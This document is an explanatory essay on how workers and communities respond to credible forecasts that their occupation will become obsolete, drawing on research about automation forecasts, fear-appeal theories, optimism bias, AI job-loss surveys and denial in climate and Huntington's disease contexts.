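# How People Respond to Credible Forecasts of Their Own Obsolescence

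## What a forecast of obsolescence is, and the main ways of responding to it

Obsolescence here means the loss of demand for what a person, occupation or place does. A forecast of obsolescence is a prediction of that loss, published early enough for the people affected to act. Government statisticians, economists, consultants and AI companies make such forecasts. Some people are indifferent to them, some refuse to believe them, some believe them and give up, and some start to prepare. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied these reactions for decades, mostly among workers in shrinking industries and people whose homes or livelihoods climate change threatens. There is less research on reactions to forecasts about AI, and it is more recent.

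### Losing a job and losing an occupation

A bartender whose bar closes loses a job but may find the same work at another bar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bartenders* profile lists 756,700 bartending jobs in the country in 2024 and projects 6% more in 2034. A medical transcriptionist, who turns doctors' dictation into written reports, is in a worse position when speech recognition takes over the typing, because every other hospital can buy the same software. The Bureau's *Medical Transcriptionists* profile lists 42,000 jobs in 2025, projects about 1,900 fewer in 2035, and attributes the decline to speech recognition and language software.

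*Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)* (Roll, De Witte and Wang, 2023) defines a job as paid work at a particular organisation and an occupation as the profession a person has trained in and identifies with. *Addressing Job Insecurity in the 21st Century* (Shoss, 2018) uses a definition of job insecurity as a perceived threat to one's employment as it currently stands. Occupational insecurity is the fear that the whole occupation will disappear. Roll and colleagues' questionnaire, tested on 1,373 British employees, distinguishes this fear from a milder one, that the occupation will survive with very different tasks. Transcriptionists have reason for both fears, since many now spend their time correcting drafts written by software.

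Surveys often blur the distinction between losing a job and losing an occupation. In a 2021 survey of 32,500 workers by the consultancy PwC, 39% believed that their job would be obsolete within five years, but Roll and colleagues remark that "occupation" would have been the accurate word. Someone who has lost a job looks for another one like it, while someone who has lost an occupation has to learn a new one, usually while earning less, and loses a place in society along with the wage.

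### Capability forecasts and displacement forecasts

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. A displacement forecast is a prediction of how many workers, or which ones, will lose their work by some date. People regularly mistake the first for the second. The best-known example is the estimate in "The Future of Employment" (2013) that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, which was often read as a prediction that 47% of jobs would be lost.

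In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was in jobs highly susceptible to automation. They asked machine learning experts to judge, from detailed task descriptions, whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm learned from those judgments which features go with automatable work, then scored 632 more occupations. Many readers took the result as a forecast of mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey (2018) replied in *Automation and the future of work* that they had estimated only what was automatable "from a technological capabilities point of view", had set no timeline, and had not tried to predict how many jobs would actually go. Five years after that reply, Roll and colleagues still cited the 2013 paper for a high risk of automation within one to two decades. Without a date, the 47% is strictly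 an estimate of exposure, not a forecast even of capability.

Simple arithmetic explains how a capability forecast can come true while a displacement forecast fails. The number of people employed in an occupation equals the amount of work customers buy, divided by the amount one worker produces:

employment = quantity demanded ÷ output per worker

Suppose software lets each transcriptionist finish twice as many reports. If hospitals order the same number of reports, half the jobs go. If cheaper reports lead hospitals to order twice as many, no jobs go. A capability forecast bears only on the bottom of the fraction, and even there only if employers buy the technology and the law lets them use it. The transcriptionists themselves are an example. Software that drafts medical reports already exists and is in common use, yet the bureau projects a fall of only 4% in ten years. (That percentage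 leaves out whatever the occupation had already lost before 2025, so it understates the damage over a longer period.)

Osborne and Frey slip a little on this point themselves. Their experts had judged waiters safe, while their algorithm had rated them at risk, and they report that the algorithm "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One such chain proves that a restaurant can run without waiters, but it is very little evidence of how many waiters will be out of work.

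For the official US projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first projects the labour force and the economy as a whole, uses that to derive output and employment for each industry, and only then projects employment by occupation. This method includes demand from the beginning, but it cannot easily account for a sudden jump in capability that has no precedent in the data.

### What makes a forecast credible

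Few people who are told that their occupation is becoming obsolete can check the claim themselves. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five things a layperson can reasonably use to judge experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Credentials do little to distinguish rival forecasters, since most have them, so people have to rely mainly on the other four.

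Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence available. A layperson in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Old forecasts about work can be checked the same way. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would take over routine, rule-based work, and Osborne and Frey note that jobs heavy in routine tasks did disappear from 1980 on. Their own 2013 forecast has done less well for the occupations it rated safest. It gave lawyers a 3.5% probability of computerisation, writers 3.8% and developers of application software 4.2%, which put all three among the safest fifth of 702 occupations. AI systems now write working software, fluent prose and usable legal drafts, and few people drawing up the list today would rate those occupations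 so safe.

A forecaster's stated reasoning is harder for an outsider to use, since the premises are often technical. Goldman suggests watching how the argument between experts goes. If one expert keeps answering the other's evidence and gets no answers back, that is some sign of greater knowledge, though fluency alone is a poor sign because it can be coached. With a forecast of obsolescence, an outsider can also check something more specific, namely whether the forecaster spells out the steps between what a machine can do and who loses work.

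Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they are independent, as Goldman shows using Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Suppose a listener thinks an occupation has a 20% chance of collapsing. A forecaster then predicts collapse, and would do so 80% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. The prediction is four times as likely if collapse is coming, so the listener should move from 20% to 50%. A second, equally reliable forecaster who independently predicts collapse should move the listener to 80%. But if the second forecaster merely repeats the first, and would have done so whether or not the first was right, the listener should stay at 50%. The dispute over the 47% estimate has the same problem, though less obviously. A Mannheim study put the share of automatable jobs at 9% and an OECD study put it at 14%, but as Osborne and Frey point out,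 both relied on the same 70 labelled occupations for information about what machines can do. If the experts who labelled them misjudged the technology, all three estimates are affected.

On incentives, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies funded. A company that sells automation gains when customers and investors believe in it, so its forecasts deserve less trust. They still deserve some, because the company may be testing systems that nobody outside has seen.

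### Denial, fatalism and adaptive action

Denial means rejecting a forecast, its meaning or its practical implications for reasons other than the evidence, whereas a doubter rejects it because the evidence is weak. Anyone who dismissed the headline that machines would wipe out 47% of jobs was right, by the researchers' own account. Denial and doubt can look identical from outside. The best way to tell them apart is probably to ask what would change the person's mind, because a doubter can usually name something.

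Fatalism means accepting the forecast and believing that nothing one does can change the outcome or soften it. A transcriptionist who concludes that she cannot keep hospitals paying for typed dictation is right, but she becomes a fatalist when she also concludes that there is no point in preparing. Shoss notes that workers who cannot remove the threat can still look for other work, train, save more, or tie less of their identity to the job. Sometimes even these options are out of reach, as for a 63-year-old with no savings and no other employer nearby, and then fatalism may be correct.

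Adaptive action is any step that reduces the expected loss, such as moving, retraining, saving or organising. Waiting can sometimes be the better choice. The bureau expects about 6,200 openings for transcriptionists each year, all of them to replace people who leave the occupation. That is roughly 15% of the workforce, against a projected net loss of about 190 jobs. If those numbers hold, ordinary departures would be many times the number of jobs lost. Retraining costs money now, and a person who waits a year can see how the software develops before deciding whether to spend it. Waiting is rational only while acting later remains possible. A person who is waiting rather than drifting knows what news would make her act.

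### From hearing the forecast to responding

Two theories from health psychology describe how a warning leads people to one of these responses. Both concern fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. A forecast of obsolescence works like a fear appeal even if the forecaster doesn't mean to frighten anyone.

In protection motivation theory, Rogers (1975) proposed that people weigh how bad the event would be, how probable it is, and how well the recommended response would work. In the original version these multiply:

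motivation to protect oneself = severity × probability × efficacy of the response

If any term is zero, the motivation is zero too, so a smoker who is certain that cigarettes kill but thinks quitting would no longer help does not quit. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* describes two sides to Rogers's 1983 revision, threat appraisal and coping. Threat appraisal is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is for them, and the revision also counts the rewards of carrying on as before. It adds the cost of responding and self-efficacy to the coping side, and it drops the strict multiplication. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the response, and *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) tested its role with 153 student smokers.

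Rogers's scheme accounts for people who do nothing, but it accounts less well for people who react against a warning. Witte (1992), in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to fill this gap. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the model as a sequence that begins with people appraising the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they do not respond. If it seems serious, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. When perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat, they try to control the danger. When threat outweighs efficacy, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down, or turning on whoever brought the message. Perceived threat thus determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they control the danger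 or their fear.

Denise, an imaginary transcriptionist, is 52 and works for a hospital group. She reads a forecast that by 2030 software will produce nearly all medical reports with no human editing. The forecast is credible by all four of the tests above.

In one version of the story she thinks of her surgeons, who mumble, and decides that the forecast applies to other hospitals, so she feels no fear and does nothing. Witte's real-life example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US authorities urged 80 million households to test for it. Efficacy was high, since tests were cheap and the remedy was easy, but most people thought their own homes were fine and hardly anyone responded.

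In another version, Denise believes the forecast and also knows of another job she could move to. Medical records specialists need a certificate at about the same level as hers, and their median pay is $51,140 a year, against $40,410 for transcriptionists. A former colleague has made the switch. Denise is frightened and enrols on a course.

In the last version she believes the forecast just as firmly, but she has no money for a course, did badly at school, and suspects that software will take over records work next. She now thinks nothing she can do will be enough to meet the threat. She stops reading about the subject, collects examples of the software's silliest errors, and tells her friends that management circulated the forecast to keep wages down. Fatalism and denial are more closely related than their definitions suggest, because believing that nothing will help makes the forecast unbearable,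 and denial is one way to cope with that.

Witte also describes a critical point, which matters for anyone who revises forecasts. Suppose Denise has moderate confidence in her course, and the predicted date moves from 2035 to 2030 to 2028. Her fear rises with each revision, but her confidence stays the same. She studies harder until she reaches the critical point, then drops out.

Threat and efficacy have no common unit in the model, and Witte says only that people compare them subjectively, so a researcher who measures neither beforehand can explain almost any reaction after the fact. Also, some reactions that look defensive are not fear control. Witte counts angry protest by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as fear control, but protest against automation can be adaptive for workers who have collective efficacy, the belief that people can achieve something together, and who may win a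 slower rollout or better severance pay. The model also fits obsolescence less well than sun exposure, because sunscreen largely prevents the harm, whereas retraining usually only reduces the loss.

### Why deindustrialization and climate risk are the test cases

Nobody has yet followed people for decades after a credible forecast about AI. Deindustrialization, the long fall in factory employment in rich countries, is the closest match to the harm, because employers stopped needing what certain workers, and sometimes whole towns, had done for generations. Climate risk is the closest match to the forecast, since scientists using many independent methods have predicted the damage decades ahead. The harm is different, though, because a flood ruins a street whether or not anyone still wants what its residents do. Shoss lists the shift away from manufacturing, climate-related displacement and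 artificial intelligence among the changes that leave workers unsure of their jobs, but the three differ in ways that limit how far findings about one apply to the others.

Forecasts of obsolescence differ in how quickly the predicted change arrives. Factory employment shrank over decades, though a particular plant could shut within weeks. Most climate damage builds up more slowly, with sudden disasters along the way. When decline is slow, much of the adjustment can happen between generations. Farming's share of the US workforce fell from over 40% in 1900 to under 2% today, largely because farmers' children took other work. AI went from barely being able to draft a paragraph to drafting contracts in well under ten years. Displacement may lag far behind AI's abilities, but if it doesn't, Denise will have to make the adjustment herself.

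These threats also differ in how visible they are. Everyone in a town learns on the same day that the plant has closed. Nobody can see a change in the average climate, and linking a single flood to it takes statistics. AI's capability is unusually easy to see, because workers can try the software on their own tasks. Displacement by AI is hard to see, because much of it consists of vacancies that employers never advertise and freelance orders that stop coming. Witte, drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on public perceptions of risk, suggests that people feel least able to act against hazards that are new, unobservable and slow to show their effects. Displacement by AI fits that description fairly well.

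Forecasts of obsolescence also differ in whom they affect. Deindustrialization fell on manual workers in particular regions. Climate damage affects every occupation on coasts, flood plains and dry farmland, though the poor have less to rebuild with. In 2013 Frey and Osborne found that workers in jobs exposed to automation tended to have less education and lower incomes. Current AI also reaches lawyers and programmers, who tend to have more savings than a laid-off steelworker and find it easier to get a hearing. But they are not concentrated in one place, which may make it harder to organise. They also have to guess whether the occupation they retrain for will last longer than the one they are leaving, whereas a steelworker could usually look for work that machines were not about to reach. Evidence from factory towns on whether retraining pays is therefore a less reliable guide to AI than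 evidence on how frightened people behave when they can see no way out.

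## How people decide whether a forecast applies to them

In one version of her story, Denise accepted that software would take over medical transcription but did nothing, because she assumed it would happen at other hospitals. To conclude that the forecast applies to her, she has to believe the general claim, see that it covers her occupation, decide whether anything about her job makes her safer than other transcriptionists, and work out whether the change will arrive before she would have left anyway.

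A person's estimate of their own risk is the product of several judgements. Suppose Denise thinks there is an 80% chance that software takes most transcription work by 2035. If it does, she gives herself a 50% chance of still being in the job when the cuts come, and if she is, a 50% chance of being cut. Her chance of losing her job to software is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so she can firmly believe the forecast and expect to avoid that outcome without making a mistake. But small errors also multiply. If she underestimates each of the three probabilities by a fifth, her estimate falls to about 10%.

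A self–other gap is a difference between the risk people see for others and the risk they see for themselves. Whether it reflects self-deception depends on which of the two judgements produces the gap and whether that judgement is wrong.

### Unrealistic optimism

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought themselves more likely to experience the good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience the bad ones. Later researchers found the same pattern for being fired and being unemployed.

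In the usual version of this test, people circle a number from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Everyone's risk must average out to the average risk, so the answers should average zero, and researchers have read a negative average as bias. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show that people who knew their own future perfectly could produce the same result. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. If those 6% circled +3 and the other 94% modestly circled −1, the average would be

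(0.06 × 3) + (0.94 × −1) = −0.76

which looks like optimism, although nobody has made an error. For the answers to balance, the unlucky 6% would need to place themselves almost sixteen times as far from zero as everyone else, and the scale stops at 3. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for this and two related artefacts, and found no optimism left over. In two of the five, people overestimated severe outcomes.

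The artefact depends on the event being rare. Being fired in an ordinary year is fairly rare, so the older findings about it are weak evidence of optimism. A forecast that software will take nearly all transcription work describes a common event for transcriptionists, so the artefact would make them look pessimistic instead. If 94% of them were going to lose their work and each knew her own fate, their average answer would be +0.76, which a researcher would report as pessimism. If transcriptionists still rated themselves safer than the average transcriptionist, it would be hard to attribute that to the scale.

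### Good news and bad news

People might also stay optimistic by giving bad news less weight than good. In the standard task, which Garrett and Sharot (2023) describe in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, a participant estimates her chance of some event, sees how often it happens to people like her, and later estimates again. For example, two workers might put their chances of losing their jobs at 40% and 20%, then learn that the rate for people like them is 30%. Both were off by ten points, but the news is good for the first and bad for the second. If the first lowers her estimate to 32% and the second raises hers only to 24%, they have updated asymmetrically.

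Many experiments with this task have found that people update their beliefs about unpleasant events more after good news than after bad, though the effect is not large. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017), Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found that their 27 participants moved about one percentage point further on good news than on bad, whereas a perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would have moved slightly further on bad news.

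Critics think the experimental design creates the effect. Some of them analysed five experiments with several methods and found no optimistic updating. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the methods were flawed. Burton, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, then tested events that people neither want nor fear. Across three preregistered experiments with 300 participants, they still saw what looked like bias, even though people have no motive to be optimistic about such events. In a replication that was not preregistered, Garrett and Sharot tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no asymmetry in updating. They also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data and argued that only the first experiment shows the effect with any consistency.

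Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), whose team included one of the earlier critics, ran an independent test in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* When the events were unpleasant, healthy participants updated more on good news than on bad news, while people with depression did not. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive. Economists who study simpler bets have mostly found no such asymmetry. Coutts (2025), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found no difference between how people handled good or bad news and how they handled neutral information. Barron, in *Belief updating*, found no asymmetry when the news concerned only money.

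The asymmetry is probably real for unpleasant personal events, at least in this task, though its cause is still disputed. It is too small to explain why a worker would believe that machines could do 30% of her occupation's tasks when experts put the figure at 75%. Errors that large do occur, but they seem to come from not knowing the experts' figure.

### Whether climate change feels distant

Another explanation for inaction is psychological distance, the sense that something will happen far away, much later, to other people, or perhaps not at all. Many campaigners thought this was the main obstacle to action on climate change, and tried to make the danger feel closer by showing pictures of local floods instead of polar bears.

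Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) dispute the idea that people fail to act on climate change because it seems distant. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, they point out that most people in opinion polls already see climate change as happening now and where they live, that people who see it as distant often act anyway, and that experiments which make it feel closer do not reliably lead to more action.

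Believing that a threat is close is easily confused with believing that it will affect you. A homeowner may think that climate change is flooding her county this year and still believe that her own street is high enough. Pictures of the flooded county will not change her mind, but a map of her street might. How people handle such specific information seems to matter. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) adapted the updating task to twenty predicted consequences of warming and linked a stronger bias towards good news with less environmentally friendly behaviour later. The link may not be causal, since people who dislike changing their habits may also dislike bad news.

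### The self–other gap at work

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany in early 2019 for *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024). More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected it to lower unemployment. A little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed themselves within five years.

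People can consistently expect unemployment to rise and expect to keep their own jobs, although the two answers together look like a case of "them, not me". If unemployment rose from 4% to 8%, everybody who had predicted a rise would be right, and so would most of those who had expected to keep their jobs. Arntz and colleagues also asked about the economy with no time limit but about the respondent's own job over five years, and they warn against comparing the two percentages directly.

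Whether someone expects mass unemployment barely predicts whether they fear for their own job, since the correlation between the two beliefs is below 0.1. The beliefs also seem to have different sources. Fear for one's own job was correlated with characteristics of that job and with past unemployment. Views on the whole economy were much less related to the respondent's work. In the United States they were related to politics, with people on the left about 0.2 standard deviations more pessimistic than people on the right.

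Arntz and colleagues told some respondents about research on industrial robots that found no fall in total hours worked. This reduced worry about national unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from people who had been most pessimistic about technology, whereas changes in worry about one's own prospects were more common among the less pessimistic. So news about the economy does not automatically change how people see their own prospects.

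### When German workers learned their own figures

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) tested how workers respond to news about their own occupation. In May and June 2022, the researchers surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany. Each picked their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what percentage of its core tasks machines could do. The researchers compared the guesses with ratings from a German government research institute, whose experts judge whether existing technology could fully take over each task.

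Of the respondents, 67.5% guessed too low, 21.4% guessed too high, and 11.1% came within five points. The guesses barely varied with the true values. People in highly automatable occupations gave nearly the same answers as everyone else, so their guesses were the furthest off.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group the rating for their own occupation and did not show it to the rest. Afterwards everyone estimated how much of their job could be done by machines, and how likely they were within two years to take a course of at least 120 hours in their present field ("further training") or to retrain for a different occupation. Because the groups were chosen at random, the differences between their answers measure the effect of seeing the rating.

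| | Half or more of core tasks automatable | Less than half automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess about own occupation | 30% | 20% |
| Median expert rating | 75% | 25% |
| Effect on belief about own job | +12.9 points | −2.4 points |
| Effect on stated likelihood of further training | +4.6 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect on stated likelihood of retraining | +5.2 points | +1.5 points |

Without the information, the most exposed workers put their likelihood of further training at 37.6%, 6.5 points below workers in safer occupations. The information raised that likelihood by almost five points, closing most of the gap. These workers also became more worried about their future, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and would give up a further 2.6% of their wages during training. In the group as a whole, uninformed workers would have given up 9.6%.

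On average, workers who hadn't seen the experts' number rated their own job 25 points less automatable than their occupation, and seeing it narrowed that gap by only 7 points. Some of the remaining gap may be wishful thinking, but some is probably knowledge of their own work, since a clerk who spends her days calming angry customers has a less automatable job than the average clerk.

The five points call for caution, because Lergetporer and colleagues measured intentions and did not check who enrolled. The effects on the most exposed workers remain statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the difference between them and the effects on less exposed workers does not. Informed workers were no keener than others to read about courses and funding, and the occupations they named for retraining were no less automatable than those the uninformed named. That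 last result is a serious practical problem, because someone who learns that her own occupation is exposed still doesn't know which others are safe. The most common obstacles people gave were money (45.4%), lack of support from their employer (45.0%) and time (35.2%), and a forecast removes none of them.

The experiment also showed a self–other gap. Two thirds of uninformed workers expected employees in general to need more training, but only half expected this of people in their own occupation. Unlike the contrast in the US and German survey, this gap is hard to explain by different time horizons.

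The ratings also described the technology of 2019, and the survey ended months before ChatGPT appeared. Office workers who thought their tasks were safe in 2022 could soon try the new technology themselves for free.

### How accurate workers' fears are

Workers judge ordinary job risk rather well. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review*, Charles Weaver (2015) compared 21 national surveys of full-time workers between 1977 and 2012. The share who thought they would probably lose their job within a year rose and fell with the unemployment rate, with a correlation of 0.70. The share who thought it would be easy to find a comparable job fell as unemployment rose, with an even stronger correlation of −0.90. In 2024 American workers were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, putting their chance of losing their job within a year at 13% on average, compared with a realised rate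 of 16% in another survey.

These results show that workers notice the conditions around them, but not that they can foresee a break with the past, such as the one AI may bring.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. In the last wave, workers on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Those who used AI at work said 25%, and the others said 18%. In the previous four waves, only people who used AI at work were asked this question.

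A minority of very frightened workers pull the 20% average above what the typical worker expects. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53% put their risk below 5%. Over two years, 20% is about 11% a year, which is surprisingly close to the 13% that workers gave for all causes. This is probably partly because workers now see AI as the main risk to their jobs, and partly because people give higher numbers when a question names a vivid cause.

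Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation with similar backgrounds and found that using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with fear 3.2 percentage points higher. The more fearful half of users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, and much less likely to use it for writing (33.9%, compared with 48.5% of the less fearful half). Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do their work.

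A randomised experiment gave a different result. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 British adults three work tasks in July 2023 and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. The users were no more worried about their jobs afterwards, and they liked AI better. Perhaps the American correlation arises partly because worried people practise hard or struggling firms push AI on their staff. But both results may be right. The British tasks were improving an email, judging two arguments and answering questions on a text, which resemble the writing that went with low fear in the American survey, and half an hour with the ChatGPT of 2023 is not much like months with the systems of 2026.

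To see whether the fears were coming true, Hartley and colleagues compared how occupations more and less exposed to AI changed after ChatGPT's release. Where expected AI use was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment rose by 0.14 points. Neither change was statistically significant. They say they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear.

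That is somewhat too strong. Hartley and colleagues' margin of error allows the share of people losing work each month, roughly 1.1%, to have risen by up to 0.37 percentage points, or about a third. When they used Anthropic's measure of exposure, which is based on what people actually use AI for, they found a statistically significant 11% fall in job postings. They distrust that measure because firms already cutting costs may adopt AI fastest. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Their postings data also end in February 2025, while workers were asked about the two years after March 2026. No data from before then could show the workers' fears to be wrong, and Hartley and colleagues leave open whether those fears are early or mistaken.

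Asking people about losing their jobs may also miss the damage. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

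The estimated gap depends heavily on the assumed trend, and higher interest rates or overhiring after the pandemic could explain part of it. But the gap fits Hartley and colleagues' finding on layoffs. An occupation can shrink for years while almost everyone in it keeps their job, because the people who lose out are those who would have been hired. An accountant may be right that she won't be laid off and still give her daughter bad advice by telling her to become an accountant.

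### The track record of the forecasts

A worker who discounts a forecast is betting that it is wrong, so it matters how often past forecasts have been wrong and in which direction.

Forecasts of job displacement have mostly been premature. US payrolls have grown from about 136 million in 2013 to nearly 160 million, although some people took Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate as a prediction of mass unemployment. Their list gave bartenders a 77% probability of computerisation, but the number of bartenders is still growing. A well-known 2016 warning that hospitals should stop training radiologists was also premature.

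Automation forecasts have been more accurate in ranking occupations by risk than in their headline claims. The OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez (2021) found in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* that, across 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by about 18% in the occupations rated least at risk and about 6% in those rated most at risk. Lergetporer and colleagues report that the German task ratings also help predict which occupations grow. People who left the riskiest occupations because of such rankings usually moved in the right direction, though the move was less urgent than the headlines suggested. However, these tests cover the years before generative AI, when the exposed occupations were mostly routine.

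Forecasts of what machines will be able to do have been wrong in both directions. Herbert Simon, whose prediction about routine work held up, also wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recent forecasters have underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest on AI test scores, and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% on a set of difficult school math competition problems by June 2022. It scored about 50%, and today's models solve nearly all of the problems.

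Forecasts of which occupations AI would reach have improved. Hartley and colleagues found that workers used AI more in occupations that researchers had scored as more exposed to language models. When an occupational group scored ten points higher on a hundred-point exposure scale, the share of its workers using AI was about 5.5 percentage points higher. The newer forecasts also reverse much of the older ranking, in which less educated workers were most at risk. Nearly half of American workers with graduate degrees now use AI at work, compared with about a fifth of those without a college degree.

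A transcriptionist has historical grounds to doubt that her hospital will cut jobs by the predicted date, but the recent record suggests she would be wrong to doubt that the software will soon be able to do the work.

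## Denial and what keeps it going

A worker may reject a well-supported forecast because believing it would frighten her or set her against people she depends on. Researchers have learned most about such motives by studying responses to illness and climate change, where they can compare people's beliefs with what doctors or climate scientists measure.

### Three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, sorted denials by their content. In literal denial, a person rejects the facts. In interpretive denial, she accepts the facts but gives them a harmless meaning, as officials do when they call torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, she accepts the facts and their usual meaning but avoids the emotional, moral or practical consequences. Typical examples would be:

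| Form | At work | On climate |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Software will never understand our surgeons." | "The planet isn't getting warmer." |
| Interpretive | "It does the typing now, but it's only a better keyboard." | "It's getting warmer, but the climate has always gone up and down." |
| Implicatory | "My trade will be gone in ten years," from someone who has neither saved money nor looked at a course | "My grandchildren won't ski here," from someone who has changed nothing |

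Cohen wrote mainly about people who know that others are suffering, and in those cases implicatory denial means shirking a duty to help. A worker whose occupation is shrinking is the victim herself, so fear probably does more than guilt to sustain her denial.

Cohen also points out that denials can be true and made in good faith. The remark about the keyboard might be an accurate forecast. He adds the paradox that, strictly speaking, calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes the speaker did know. Anyone who says a colleague is "in denial" in this strict sense is claiming to know what she really believes. Defining denial as rejection for reasons other than the evidence avoids the paradox, but someone still has to find out what those reasons are.

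### A Norwegian town that knew

Implicatory denial is easiest to study where nobody disputes the facts. *Living in Denial* describes the American sociologist Kari Norgaard's fieldwork in 2000 and 2001 in a rural Norwegian community she calls Bygdaby. Snow arrived two months late that winter. Ice fishing was impossible, the ski industry spent heavily on artificial snow, and newspapers blamed global warming. But residents did not write to the editor, press politicians or cut down on fossil fuels.

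The people Norgaard met were well informed and worried. One woman told her that she was often afraid when she thought about climate change, but that it didn't enter her everyday life. A teacher quoted in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* said, "We live in one way, and we think in another." Norgaard calls this a double reality. Following the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, she argues that people learn from the people around them which subjects to notice and which to leave alone, until the silence feels natural.

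Denial can persist without anyone lying. In *Living in Denial*, a review of Norgaard's book, Harding (2015) remarks that the rural Norwegians she studied had no interest in deceiving others but many motives to deceive themselves. Skeptical Science's *Living in Denial in Norway* notes that they also had little contact with the campaigns that spread misinformation in the United States, so propaganda is an unlikely cause.

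Norgaard was one observer in one town, so her study cannot show how common the pattern is. A feeling of powerlessness is also a simpler explanation than denial for the residents' inaction. No household in Bygdaby could bring back the snow by driving less, and a student told Norgaard that many people probably thought they couldn't do anything about it. But powerlessness does not explain why residents thought so little about how farming would change or what the town would do without reliable snow, since they could have planned for both.

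Surveys will tend to miss implicatory denial. A worker who ticks "very likely" when asked whether her occupation will disappear counts as accepting the forecast, even if she has never let it affect a decision.

### Information avoidance

Denial is easier to keep up if people never see the evidence. Huntington's disease shows this well because a single test gives a definite answer. The disease damages movement and thinking, usually starting between the ages of 30 and 50, and kills people about twenty years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene, and everyone who carries it eventually falls ill. The blood test has been available since 1993 and costs $200 to $300. There is no cure, but the result matters for decisions about children, money and retirement.

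In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey followed 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease who had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% took it. At regular visits, examiners looked for signs of the disease and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Those with unmistakable signs put their chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them put it at zero. Across all participants, a ten-point rise in real risk went with a rise of only about one point in their own estimate.

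Untested people also planned as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, but untested people retired at the same rate as those who knew they were healthy. Oster and colleagues' explanation is that an untested person can go on believing she is well, and a bad result would end that belief for good. For some people, losing that belief outweighs what they could gain by planning.

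*Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) offers a different explanation for part of the optimism. Huntington's damages brain areas that people need to recognise their own impairments. In several studies, patients judged other people's abilities accurately but overrated their own. The paper also notes that people with the most visible signs were the most likely to put their risk at zero, whereas Oster and colleagues' model predicts that nobody should move to zero as the risk rises.

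Their objection weakens the most striking numbers, since the people with unmistakable signs are also the most likely to have brain damage from the disease. Brain damage does much less to explain the low rate of testing, because many of the participants had never inherited the gene.

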